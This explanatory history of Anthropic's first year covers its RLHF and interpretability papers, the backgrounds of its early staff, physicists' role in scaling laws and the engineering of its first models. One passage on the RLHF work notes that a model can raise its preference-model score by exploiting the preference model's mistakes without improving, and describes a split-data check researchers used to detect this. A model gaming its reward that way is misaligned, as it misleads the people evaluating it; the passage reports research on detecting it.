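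Anthropic's work on full RLHF appeared in April 2022 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Bai performed most of the RLHF experiments, and Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the software for reinforcement learning on large language models. Ndousse had been at OpenAI, but neither he nor Jones co-wrote either of the two OpenAI human-feedback papers counted above.

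The new group collected its data by having paid workers chat with a 52-billion-parameter model, which offered two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, whereas the Reflection team had trained its judges to agree with the researchers. About once a week, Bai's group retrained the models on the new data and gave the workers the improved versions.

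They also looked for regularities, much as Kaplan had done with language models. For much of the training, the score from the preference model followed a simple rule:

gain in score ≈ k × √D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have drifted from the original model's, and k is a constant for each run. Quadrupling D only about doubles the gain.

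A language model's score can rise without its answers getting better, because it may be exploiting mistakes in the preference model. To test for this, the group split its data in half and trained a preference model on each half. They trained the language model to score well on one and used the other to check the results. The two gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second.

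The team's inexperience showed. Bai and colleagues wrote that they did "not have much experience applying RL techniques to large generative models", that training had sometimes been unstable, and that they expected to do better with practice. Few people had that experience in 2022, but some of those who did worked on OpenAI's Reflection team. Even so, the paid workers preferred the best Anthropic model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers said to interpret this result with caution.

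The two companies' researchers were still talking to each other. Christiano, Leike and Wu all helped with both Anthropic papers by discussing the work or commenting on drafts.

### Interpretability: Olah and a new subject

Olah's old group stayed behind as well. In 2020 he published three papers on circuits in an image-recognition network, all with the same five co-authors, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. Of the six, only Olah was at Anthropic a year later. All six are also on the paper about CLIP, which came out in March 2021, after Olah had left OpenAI. Goh led that project, while Olah wrote part of the paper, developed one of its techniques for visualising neurons and mentored every member of the team.

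Anthropic's first long interpretability paper followed in December 2021. It has 25 authors, but this is one of the cases where the list says very little, since Anthropic put most of its technical staff on it. The central ideas came out of a year of conversations and experiments among four people:

- Olah led the project and developed its basic ideas.
- Nelson Elhage created the small models they studied and wrote Garcon, the software that let them look inside models of any size.
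- Catherine Olsson worked out what dozens of individual neurons and other components responded to.
- Neel Nanda improved the group's understanding of how those components combine, and analysed the small models with Olah.

None of the four except Olah had been an author of the OpenAI circuits papers or the one on CLIP.

Both the staff and the subject changed. At OpenAI the group had mostly studied neurons that respond to images, but the Anthropic group studied language models. It made its early progress on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from earlier words to later ones. Olah found a kind that the group named induction heads. If a text has already mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" comes up again, an induction head finds the word that followed it last time and makes "Potter" more probable. This requires another attention head, in an earlier layer of the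 network, that has marked each word with the one before it.

Neurons in language models were much harder to interpret than those in image models, and the group learned little from them that year, so Olah's experience of reading neurons in image networks was less directly useful than it might seem. Leaving his colleagues behind was probably also less of a loss, because much of the method had to be new anyway. He kept in touch with them, and the paper's acknowledgements include Goh, Cammarata and Chelsea Voss, another author of the CLIP paper.

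### Did a safety team leave, or the GPT-3 team?

People on AI-safety forums still argue about whether to describe Anthropic's founders as having led safety and policy at OpenAI. Critics call this description misleading because the founders also led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which did more than almost anything else to start the race for larger language models.

Strong evidence supports the critics' version. The contribution statement for GPT-3 ends with "Dario Amodei designed and led the research." When OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on 29 December 2020, it praised his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and his role in setting the direction of research with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. He had led the safety team only from 2016 to 2018, before he took charge of research. Nicholas Joseph, who worked on code-writing models at OpenAI and later ran the main stage of model training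 at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that Anthropic founders had done much of the early work on scaling laws and that many of the people who made GPT-3 were now at Anthropic.

Amodei himself favored scaling up quickly. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao reports that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand graphics processors of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen was considered a lot. Some colleagues wanted to increase the size more gradually.

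The other side can point to the founders' work besides GPT-3. Daniela Amodei, Olah and Clark held jobs in safety, interpretability and policy. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, and he and Brown had worked on human feedback since the 2017 paper, well before GPT-3.

Amodei also made a safety argument for building large models at the time. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values, which small models couldn't do. He also argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but hold back the release to leave time to make the result safe.

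Anthropic's own experiments gave some support to the first part of this argument, though the company had an interest in the conclusion and the results came two years after GPT-3. When Bai and colleagues trained models of different sizes with human feedback, the small ones got worse at many standard tests, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. A researcher with access only to small models would have concluded that making a model safer makes it less capable, which was not true of the large ones.

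The idea that OpenAI could get ahead and then take its time has held up much less well. Critics ask why anyone who wanted time for safety work would publish the scaling laws and the description of GPT-3, which showed competitors what to build. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into large language models because of GPT-3. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of publishing the paper.

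Neither OpenAI's safety team nor its GPT-3 team moved to Anthropic as a whole. All the Reflection team members on the summarising paper stayed at OpenAI or went elsewhere, as did everyone on the circuits papers except Olah, and 23 of the 31 GPT-3 authors were not at Anthropic a year later. Anthropic got the people who had directed GPT-3 and several of those who had managed safety and policy, including Dario Amodei, who had done both jobs. Most of the researchers among them had worked on scaling in 2019 and 2020. Most of the people who had spent those two years on human feedback were still at OpenAI when the company announced Amodei's departure.

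## Who was on the staff at the end of the first year?

OpenAI's author lists help to identify people who followed the founders to Anthropic, but not people Anthropic hired from elsewhere. The best evidence for the whole staff is a pair of papers that Anthropic published in December 2021, one on alignment and one on interpretability. Their author lists and acknowledgements include 26 people who certainly or almost certainly worked there and three more who probably did. Fourteen of these people had worked at OpenAI.

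### What the alignment paper studied

Askell and colleagues wanted to turn a language model into a general assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a real attempt at the task. An honest one is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. A harmless one politely refuses to help someone build a bomb. The researchers accepted that these aims can conflict and that all three are partly a matter of judgement.

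The simplest method they tried was a prompt, which is text the model reads before the user's request. Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a good assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and the model continued in the same manner. In tests where a model picked the better of two replies, the prompt helped larger models more. The models also often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request.

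The long prompt made small models worse at other tasks, such as writing code, probably because they handled it poorly. Large models did about as well with it as without it.

A prompt that long also takes up much of the model's context window, so the group looked for a way to remove it. They trained a second copy of the model to assign nearly the same probabilities to the text that follows, without the prompt, as the original did with it. They called this context distillation.

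They didn't think prompting would be enough, because a model that imitates an honest-sounding assistant may, for example, imply that it can book a flight when it can't. So the rest of the paper deals with the preference models that Yuntao Bai and Anna Chen worked on.

### The 22 authors

Askell and colleagues arranged their names in three groups, with Kaplan, who led the project, last of all:

- Amanda Askell, Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Ben Mann, all formerly of OpenAI, did the core research or built the core infrastructure together with Yuntao Bai, Anna Chen, Dawn Drain, Deep Ganguli and Andy Jones.
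- Nova DasSarma, Nelson Elhage, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, Danny Hernandez, Jackson Kernion, Kamal Ndousse and Catherine Olsson made other contributions.
- Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan are six of the seven co-founders.

Thirteen of the 22 had worked at OpenAI. This group differs slightly from the thirteen in the known founding cohort because it includes Hernandez but not Daniela Amodei, who is not an author of the paper.

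All six of the co-founders had worked at OpenAI, but only four of the nine core contributors and three of the other seven had. Leaving out the co-founders, that is 7 of 16, so within a year of the walkout, people from OpenAI were probably already a minority of the researchers and engineers below the founders. The earlier careers of Chen, DasSarma and Kernion are unclear, though, and if two of them had worked at OpenAI, its former staff would have been the majority.

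### The people who were not authors

The interpretability paper has the same 22 authors and three more, Tom Conerly, Liane Lovitt and Neel Nanda. That makes 25 people.

Askell and colleagues also thank five people for supporting their project: Daniela Amodei, Jia Yuan Loke, Liane Lovitt, Taylor Rogalski and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. Daniela Amodei was Anthropic's president. Lovitt was almost certainly an employee too, having been an author of the interpretability paper and tested its explanations for the writers.

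The evidence for the other three is weaker. The alignment paper's acknowledgements list these five separately from the people who commented on the draft, who include outsiders such as Jan Leike of OpenAI. Two of the five worked at Anthropic, so the other three probably did too. Loke and Telleen-Lawton also appear in the interpretability paper's acknowledgements, straight after Daniela Amodei and beside Lovitt. But that list also includes Leike, Paul Christiano and others who did not work for the company, so being on it doesn't prove that someone was an employee.

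Sorting everyone by their last known employer gives this table:

| Last known employer before Anthropic | People | Number | Known to have worked at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei, Askell, Brown, Clark, Henighan, Hernandez, Joseph, Mann, McCandlish, Ndousse, Olah | 12 | Yes |
| Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI | Kaplan | 1 | Yes |
| Google Brain in 2018, any later job unclear | Olsson | 1 | Yes, but left by 2018 |
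| California Institute of Technology | Bai | 1 | No |
| Microsoft | Drain | 1 | No |
| Stanford University | Ganguli | 1 | No |
| Stripe | Elhage | 1 | No |
| 3A Institute, Australian National University | Hatfield-Dodds | 1 | No |
| GSA Capital until 2019, then independent research | Jones | 1 | No |
| Not established | Chen, Conerly, DasSarma, Kernion, Lovitt, Nanda | 6 | No |
| Not established, and job at Anthropic only probable | Loke, Rogalski, Telleen-Lawton | 3 | No |

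### Two doubtful cases

Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University and a researcher at OpenAI. Coconote's *Exploring AI Development and Safety* transcribes a conversation among the co-founders in which he says he had been a professor for about six years when he started working on AI. He was bored with physics, and Dario Amodei kept showing him results that suggested AI models were very general. Kaplan kept up at least some of his university work, since a doctoral student he supervised at Johns Hopkins finished in 2018.

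He belongs in the OpenAI column because he led the scaling-laws research there and resigned with the other six. Someone sorting people by main employer might well put him under Johns Hopkins instead. His university post could also be why AI Business left him off its list of former OpenAI staff in June 2021, although the list also omits Olah, who had no such post.

Olsson raises a different problem, because she had left OpenAI well before the walkout and Anthropic didn't take her from there at all.

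Thirteen of the 22 authors had worked at OpenAI at some time and knew at least some of its people and habits. Twelve moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, or eleven (half the total) if Kaplan counts as a professor. Thirteen is the better number for judging how much experience of OpenAI the new company had, and twelve or eleven is better for judging how many staff OpenAI lost.

### The people from elsewhere

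Bai came from theoretical physics. The Burke Institute, a physics centre at the California Institute of Technology, lists Bai in *Postdoctoral Fellows* as a fellow from 2018 to 2021 whose next position was "Anthropic (non academia)". The three other fellows with the same dates all went on to academic posts.

Drain had already trained code models at Microsoft. *DeepDebug* (Drain, Clement and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that repairs faulty Python programs. Training it required many faulty programs, so the group reversed records of programmers' corrections and used them to train one model to introduce bugs into working code. A second model then learned to fix those bugs. On the group's own tests, it fixed 68% of bugs at the first attempt, and 75% when it was also given the programs' error reports. At Anthropic, Drain trained the code models for the December paper.

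The DeepDebug paper came out in May 2021 and lists Drain's affiliation as Microsoft. This suggests that Drain joined Anthropic after the founding cohort, but it isn't conclusive, because researchers often list the institution where they did the work even after leaving it.

Ganguli had been the first research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. For the alignment paper, he ran the experiments on toxic language. He gave each model 1,000 openings, half of them toxic, and scored 25 continuations of each.

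Elhage had been an engineer at Stripe, and Hatfield-Dodds came from the 3A Institute in Australia with a doctorate in computer science still unfinished.

The work of the other six is easier to establish than their earlier careers:

- Chen worked on preference models.
- DasSarma helped run the research cluster, the group of machines on which Anthropic trained its models.
- Kernion improved the alignment tests and found workers to try out the models.
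- Nanda worked on interpretability.
- Conerly and Lovitt tested ways of explaining the interpretability results.

Some of the staff who came from outside OpenAI may already have known people at Anthropic. Elhage and Daniela Amodei had both worked at Stripe, though they may never have met there. Ganguli had a doctorate in computational neuroscience from New York University, where Olsson had begun one in the same subject. These overlaps don't show how anyone got the job.

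### Was "Andrew Jones" Andy Jones?

AI Business's article of June 2021 named one outsider, Andrew Jones of Cartograph.ai. He is most likely Andy Jones, the engineer on the December paper and the only Jones among its 25 authors.

Jones's dates fit, since Humantic AI's *Andy J*, a page in a commercial directory of professional profiles, lists him as joining Anthropic in April 2021, two months before the article. He had been a researcher at the investment firm GSA Capital until early 2019. He also wrote on a forum for effective altruists that he had worked as a machine-learning researcher and as a quantitative trader, using mathematical models to trade.

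Cartograph.ai doesn't fit Jones's record as well. His personal website doesn't mention a company called Cartograph, and his Humantic AI profile has no entry for it and lists him as "retired" between March 2019 and March 2021. The same profile mentions a period of "bathrobe AI research". During those years he wrote a paper on his own about scaling laws for board games, in which he used small AIs on small boards to learn about large AIs on large ones. Askell and colleagues cite it next to the scaling laws that Kaplan had measured at OpenAI.

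AI Business was very probably writing about Andy Jones. It may have confused his background with that of another Andrew Jones, or he may have had a small company that he left out of his later profiles. A mix-up seems slightly more likely, since two separate accounts of his career don't mention the company. Either way, he had not come from OpenAI, so the count stays the same.

### From seven people to about forty

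The first reliable figure for the whole company dates from April 2022. Anthropic announced that it had raised another $580 million and described itself as a growing team of around 40 people. Before that, the number of staff has to come from adding up names:

| Date | Known staff | Of whom had worked at OpenAI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020, at the resignations | 7 | 7 | 100% |
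| Early June 2021 | 14 | 13 | 93% |
| End of December 2021 | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| April 2022 | About 40 | 14, if nobody left or followed | About 35% |

The June figure covers only the founding cohort and Andy Jones, and it almost certainly overstates the share of staff who came from OpenAI. AI Business could easily have missed people, and by December Elhage and Nanda had been working on interpretability with Olah and Olsson for about a year. If Elhage and Nanda were already employees in June, the share was 13 out of 16, or 81%.

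The December figure leaves out Loke, Rogalski and Telleen-Lawton; including them would make it 14 out of 29, or 48%. Some of the six people whose earlier employers are unclear could also have worked at OpenAI, which would raise the share, but none of them is on AI Business's list or credited on OpenAI's papers on scaling, GPT-3, human feedback and interpretability.

Individual figures are uncertain, but hiring clearly shifted away from OpenAI. Twelve more people are visible in December than in June, and Hernandez is the only one of them known to have come from OpenAI. He may have been at Anthropic all along. One would expect this shift given the separation agreement's limits on recruiting at OpenAI, but hiring from there would probably have slowed somewhat anyway, because the founders had already taken the people they most wanted who were willing to come.

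It is harder to tell how fast the company grew in early 2022. The count rises from 26 people in December to about 40 in April. The roughly fourteen additional people could all be new recruits, or some could have been on the staff in December without appearing in either paper.

Jones surveyed his colleagues and found 24 technical staff, half of them with doctorates and most of those in physics. The interpretability paper has 25 authors, or 24 without Clark, the policy director, and 23 if Lovitt was not technical staff either. Jones wrote only that he had done the survey "a while ago", but if it dates from around the end of 2021, the two papers list nearly all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

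### Who is missing

Operations staff are the largest gap. Anthropic was already recruiting them at its launch, and people who handle accounts, contracts and hiring rarely write papers. Loke, Rogalski and Telleen-Lawton may have done this kind of work, but the phrase "support with this project" is too vague to confirm it.

Askell recruited and trained the outside workers who chatted with the models, but they aren't counted as staff because they were contractors.

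People who stayed only briefly are also easy to miss. Nanda appears in these sources because he helped write a paper. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a three-hour video about that paper, he mentions that he no longer works at Anthropic. An engineer who arrived in March, left in September and contributed to neither paper would not appear in these sources. An author could also have left before December and still be on the list, so the 26 are people who worked at Anthropic during the first year, but not necessarily at the end of it.

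The papers can also miss new arrivals and staff who don't publish. Someone who joined in November might have had no time to contribute to a December paper, and a policy or security specialist might have had no reason to. The former OpenAI staff mostly came early, and many were already well known, so they are easier to find than later recruits from elsewhere. Their true share of the staff at the end of 2021 was therefore probably below 54%. If the three probable employees did work there and the papers missed another five people, none of them from OpenAI, the share was 14 out of 34, or 41%.

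## How many of the first staff were physicists, and what did they do?

Of the 26 people known to have worked at Anthropic in its first year, at least five had doctorates in physics:

| Person | Doctorate | Subject | Kind of physics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jared Kaplan | Harvard, 2009 | Particles and gravity | Theory |
| Sam McCandlish | Stanford | Quantum gravity | Theory |
| Yuntao Bai | Finished in 2018 | Particle physics | Theory |
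| Dario Amodei | Princeton | Networks of nerve cells | Biophysics, both theory and experiment |
| Tom Henighan | Stanford, 2016 | Vibrations in solids | Experiment |

The three theorists had worked on subjects far from language models. McCandlish's profile for a government fellowship, *Samuel Russel McCandlish* (2012), lists string theory and the early universe among his interests. Bai's field was the mathematics of particle collisions. One paper from that field, *Scattering Forms and the Positive Geometry of Kinematics, Color and the Worldsheet* (2017), derives the formulas for collisions from geometric shapes, the simplest of which is a line segment.

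Henighan and Amodei had both built or run laboratory equipment. Henighan used an X-ray laser to measure how atoms move in solids, and before that spent a year finding ways to pull on hundreds of DNA molecules at once instead of a few. Amodei modelled neural circuits and developed devices for recording from nerve cells, according to *Dario Amodei*, a profile by the Hertz Foundation, a charity that funds doctoral students. His subject was close to Ganguli's, but Ganguli is not in the table because his doctorate was in computational neuroscience. Someone counting physicists by research subject could reasonably include both or neither.

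The five identified physicists make up about a fifth of the 23 or 24 technical staff who wrote the December 2021 papers, and the three theorists about an eighth. The real share of physicists was probably higher. In Andy Jones's survey, most of the twelve doctorates were in physics, which implies at least seven physicists among 24 technical staff, or 29%. The other two or more may be among the people whose earlier careers are unclear, or Jones may have done his survey after more people had joined.

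The co-founder count has a similar gap. Anjney Midha, an investor whom Amodei had called while planning the company, said in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) that four of the seven had physics backgrounds. Only three of them are in the table. The fourth may have studied physics without taking a doctorate in it, or Midha may have miscounted.

### How a physicist chooses the next model

In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan (2025) said physics trained him to find the largest trends and make them as precise as possible. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he would ask whether they were sure it wasn't a power law. Although a lot of money can depend on the answer, he called this a dumb question.

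The scaling law for model size, with the constants that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, is:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters. The loss L, the average prediction error, is easier to picture as a probability: a model with loss L typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of e^−L. Putting four sizes into the formula gives:

| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
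| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 million | 3.27 | 3.8% |
| 150 million | 2.74 | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10.0% |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 14.5% |

Each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by about 16%. The largest model in the 2020 experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, so the last row is a forecast.

Suppose a laboratory has trained only the models with 150 million and 1.5 billion parameters and is deciding whether to pay for one with 15 billion. The second model had 1.35 billion more parameters than the first, and its loss was 16% lower. If the decline were exponential, every further 1.35 billion parameters would cut the loss by another 16%. The 15-billion model is ten such steps away, so its loss would be 0.40 and it would give the correct token a probability of 67%, which would be spectacular. The power law predicts a loss of 1.93, which would still be good.

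Two points aren't enough to determine which curve is right, so the laboratory trains a third model, which takes very little compute. For 15 million parameters, the exponential curve predicts a loss of 2.79 and the power law predicts 3.27, so the laboratory can measure the model's loss to see which forecast to trust.

Much of the skill is in choosing what to plot. When Kaplan and colleagues counted all the parameters, models with different numbers of layers seemed to follow different trends. When they left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and mark their positions, nearly all the models followed a single trend. They also found that a model's shape hardly mattered. A wide network with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Designers could therefore concentrate on size, data and computing power rather than shape.

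A laboratory with more computing power must next decide how to divide it between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as computing power raised to 0.73, and the amount of text as computing power raised to 0.27. With ten times the computing power, a laboratory should make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. A 1.5-billion-parameter model would be followed by one with about 8 billion. The expected fall in loss is 11%, less than the 16% above, because the model is 5.4 times larger rather than ten times.

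This advice needs explaining, because the same paper found that increasing the text tenfold lowers the loss by about 20%, more than increasing the parameters tenfold would. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs less text to reach the same loss. It also connects the advice with the decision to build models as large as GPT-3.

Later work at DeepMind overturned this advice, and by 2023 Amodei was giving Midha a different rule, in which model size and the amount of training text each grow as the square root of computing power. With ten times the computing power, the next model is then 3.2 times larger and has 4.7 billion parameters, instead of the 8 billion given by the old rule. With a thousand times the computing power, the old rule makes the model 155 times larger and the new one makes it 32 times larger. Extrapolating this far is useful, but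 it magnifies a small error in an exponent.

### The physicists' work at Anthropic

Kaplan brought this method to Anthropic's alignment research. Askell and colleagues trained seven models of increasing size, each roughly four times larger than the one before, and gave every one of them 400 billion tokens of text. All seven had nearly the same proportions, which the 2020 work had suggested were about right. The number of layers therefore determined the size:

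N ≈ 197,000 × (number of layers)^3

The largest model in the series had 64 layers and 52 billion parameters. Because the models differed in little besides size, the group could plot honesty or helpfulness against size, much as Kaplan had plotted loss.

McCandlish led pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He often worked on it with Kaplan, and he also coordinated the company's engineering and research. Henighan managed the research cluster and studied the rounding errors and other numerical problems that can spoil a large training run. Kaplan led the alignment project and ran many of its experiments on prompts. Amodei, the chief executive, gave advice.

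Bai suggested comparing data that ranks answers with data that only marks them good or bad. The good-or-bad labels turned out to be better for a preference model's early training, even though rankings contain more information. Models that started with the labels were about 5 percentage points more accurate after 500 further comparisons on a new task, and 2 points more accurate after 5,000.

Some of the authors were surprised. They suggested that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed order, which it has to unlearn when a new task ranks things differently. They created artificial data to test this idea, and the results supported it.

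This fits a sentence in Anthropic's job advertisements. A recent one, *Research Engineer, Knowledge Team*, describes AI research as an empirical science with "as much in common with physics and biology" as with traditional computer science. The sentence is about method. In the advertisement, Anthropic seeks very experienced Python programmers with good machine-learning research experience, not specifically physicists.

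The comparison with biology fits the first staff less well. Amodei had done postdoctoral research on proteins and cancer, and Ganguli and Catherine Olsson had studied neuroscience, but none of the first staff is known to have come from a biology department. Amodei told Midha that biology was the classic example of a field where newcomers need years of study before they can contribute. His case for hiring physicists depended on newcomers to AI being able to contribute sooner.

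### Did the skills transfer?

Amodei argued that in a young, fast-moving field, talented generalists often do better than people with long experience. Midha remembered him believing early on that enough physicists and a few infrastructure engineers in one room could outdo larger and richer teams. By 2023 Anthropic had hired a number of physicists, and Amodei said the company had statistics showing that this approach worked, though he did not give them.

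He made a similar argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, where he said that theoretical physicists "can learn things really fast" and that newcomers see a field with fresh eyes. His example was his own early work on scaling, in which he made a network bigger and plotted what happened. In the co-founders' conversation that Anthropic recorded, one of them said that physicists are arrogant, so they keep attempting ambitious things. In this account, many AI researchers had become timid after decades of disappointment.

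Bai is the best evidence for this view. His entry in LLMpeople, a directory of AI researchers (*Yuntao Bai*, 2026), lists no job between his physics fellowship and Anthropic, yet within a year he was running many of the company's alignment experiments.

Henighan's change of career took longer. He did machine-learning projects for Stanford courses in 2015, while working on his physics doctorate. He did more in 2017, worked as an engineer at a small AI company and taught himself reinforcement learning from materials OpenAI had published. He had four years of practice by the time OpenAI hired him in July 2019, though his physics background may also have helped.

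A physics doctorate wasn't necessary for this kind of work either. In his 2025 talk, Kaplan praised board-game research that Andy Jones, a former trader, had done with perhaps a single graphics processor. Danny Hernandez had come to scaling laws from a video-streaming company. Amodei told Fridman that anyone could have done the early scaling experiments if somebody had told them it was important.

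The evidence is also biased, because the physicists who appear on Anthropic's papers are those who were hired and did well enough to be credited. Without the company's statistics, or any record of the physicists it rejected or let go, outsiders cannot compare physicists with computer scientists of similar ability.

### Did physicists hire their friends?

Kaplan left physics partly because he was bored and partly because he wanted "to hang out with more of" his friends. He had met many of Anthropic's founders during his physics career, and he recalled helping to recruit McCandlish. Chris Olah, who isn't a physicist, met Amodei and Kaplan on a visit to the Bay Area when he was 19 and they were postdoctoral researchers.

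The five physicists' education shows how close the circle was:

- Kaplan and Amodei were both undergraduates at Stanford and later held Hertz fellowships, which Kaplan won in 2005 and Amodei in 2007.
- McCandlish was about to start his doctorate at Stanford in 2012, and Henighan finished his in the physics department there in 2016, so they probably overlapped for several years.
- Kaplan and Bai had the same doctoral adviser, the theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed, though they finished nine years apart.

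Four of the five had studied at Stanford, and the fifth, Bai, had trained under Kaplan's former adviser, Nima Arkani-Hamed. The encyclopedia entry *Jared Kaplan* names Arkani-Hamed as Kaplan's adviser, and *Nima Arkani Hamed CV & Bibliography* (Arkani-Hamed, 2025) names him as Bai's.

Shared departments are weak evidence by themselves. Stanford is a large university near most of the big AI laboratories and has sent many graduates to them. Arkani-Hamed's CV lists seven students who finished between 2013 and 2023, and Bai is the only one at Anthropic. Most of the others stayed in academic physics. Kaplan may have known of Bai through their adviser, but there is no record of how Bai got the job.

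Their work together at OpenAI is a much stronger connection. Dario Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan all co-wrote the 2020 scaling-laws paper. In a March 2022 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the Amodeis said that most of their roughly 35 employees had worked together before, at other companies or in academia, and that many of the founders knew each other from physics.

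Four of the five early physicists came as part of an existing group, so friendship explains why most of them joined. Physicists' skills better explain why the company kept looking for more. Amodei nearly gave both reasons when he told Midha that, because several co-founders were physicists, they thought of physics as one place to find raw talent. Founders with other backgrounds might have found equally good recruits in economics or chemistry.

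Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI* asks whether theoretical physicists have flocked to the leading laboratories because of unique abilities or herd behaviour. Neither explanation is specific to Anthropic. Roberts, a physicist, thinks people can understand a neural network as they understand a large collection of atoms, by studying the whole system. By the time of the interview, Anthropic's success had become a reason for other companies to hire physicists, so their hiring is weak evidence of why Anthropic's founders did so in 2021.

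### New, or brought from OpenAI?

The physicists came mostly from OpenAI's scaling group, which was part of its safety team. Anthropic's co-founders recall doing the scaling work there because forecasts of AI progress would help people take safety seriously. According to their entries in The Org, a business directory, Sam McCandlish built the group that studied scaling, and Tom Henighan was on the safety team until January 2021.

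Four of the 13 people in the founding cohort were physicists. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) had ten authors, at least four of them physicists. Five of the ten moved to Anthropic, and four of those five were physicists.

Of the twelve first-year staff not known to have worked at OpenAI, only Bai (8%) is known to have a physics doctorate. The true share could be much higher, because the earlier careers of half of the twelve are unclear. Jones's survey implies that there were at least seven physicists overall, two more than have been identified. If both were among these twelve, the share would be 25%, close to that of the founding cohort.

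## What engineering did the first models need, and who did it?

Anthropic's physicists used scaling laws to help decide how large a model to train, but the training was mostly engineering work. The company started with no software of its own. By December 2021, its staff had trained seven language models, the largest about 30% the size of GPT-3.

Of the 400 billion tokens on which Askell and colleagues trained each model, 220 billion came from web pages and 128 billion from books. About a tenth of the material was Python code. The models differed in size, and so in the arithmetic they needed:

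| Layers | Parameters | Arithmetic operations | Time on one processor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 13 million | 3.0 × 10^19 | 3 days |
| 6 | 42 million | 1.0 × 10^20 | 9 days |
| 10 | 197 million | 4.7 × 10^20 | 6 weeks |
| 16 | 810 million | 1.9 × 10^21 | 6 months |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 6.5 × 10^21 | 20 months |
| 40 | 13 billion | 3.0 × 10^22 | 8 years |
| 64 | 52 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 31 years |

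The last column is only an illustration. It assumes an Nvidia A100, the leading AI processor of 2021, doing 125 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its advertised maximum.

A rule of thumb confirms the operation counts. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, or four more operations. So:

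operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the largest model, multiplying 6 by 52 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens gives 1.25 × 10^23 operations. The published figure is slightly lower, at 1.24 × 10^23, because the model's 64 layers contain 51.5 billion parameters. This calculation leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which would add about 8% by a fuller formula in the 2020 scaling-laws paper.

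GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the same rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations for its training. Anthropic's largest model needed about 40% as many. The six smaller models together needed a third as many as the largest, so most of the computing power went into a single training run.

### Why one processor was not enough

If one processor would take 31 years to train a model, a thousand working at the same rate would finish in eleven and a half days, but only if the software kept them all busy.

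The largest model, like GPT-3, is also too big to train in one GPU's memory. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter itself, its latest correction, and running averages that steady the next correction. That comes to about 825 gigabytes for this model, and an A100 holds at most 80.

Engineers can put a complete copy of a small model on every processor. Each copy processes different text and computes its own corrections, then the processors average the corrections and apply the same change to every copy. The 52-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on one processor, so engineers have to divide the model as well as the text.

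One common way is to give each group of processors some of the layers. Suppose eight groups hold eight layers each. The second group can't start until the first has finished, so if they handle one batch of text at a time, each group works for an eighth of the time and waits for the rest. The remedy is to cut the batch into pieces and send them through one after another, as on an assembly line. With p groups and m pieces, the share of time that each group spends working is:

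m / (m + p − 1)

With 8 groups and 32 pieces, the processors are busy 32/39 of the time, or 82%. Smaller pieces reduce the waiting further, but they give each processor less to do at once, which also wastes time. Engineers can also divide the arithmetic within a layer, but this requires even more communication between processors.

Mistakes in training software can mislead researchers as well as waste money. Nicholas Joseph told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that people new to scaling often get something wrong and find that more computing power doesn't produce a better model. They can't easily tell whether they have reached a real limit or made an error. A company that planned its models with scaling laws therefore needed training software it could trust.

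### The cluster and the sampling system

Nova DasSarma helped manage Anthropic's research cluster and described the work to 80,000 Hours in March 2022. A cluster consists of processors, memory and the cables between them, and its designer mostly trades price against the speed of the connections. If the cables are too slow, expensive processors sit idle while they wait for data. DasSarma put the price of an A100 processor at about $24,000, so a thousand would have cost nearly a fifth of the $124 million that Anthropic raised in May 2021.

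Machines also break. A thousand processors might fill 125 machines, and if each fails once in three years, one will fail about every nine days. Because the processors all work on the same step, one failure can stop the whole run. Engineers regularly save the model's state and use scheduling software to move work away from broken machines. The same software lets researchers share a cluster, so one person's experiments can use processors others have left idle.

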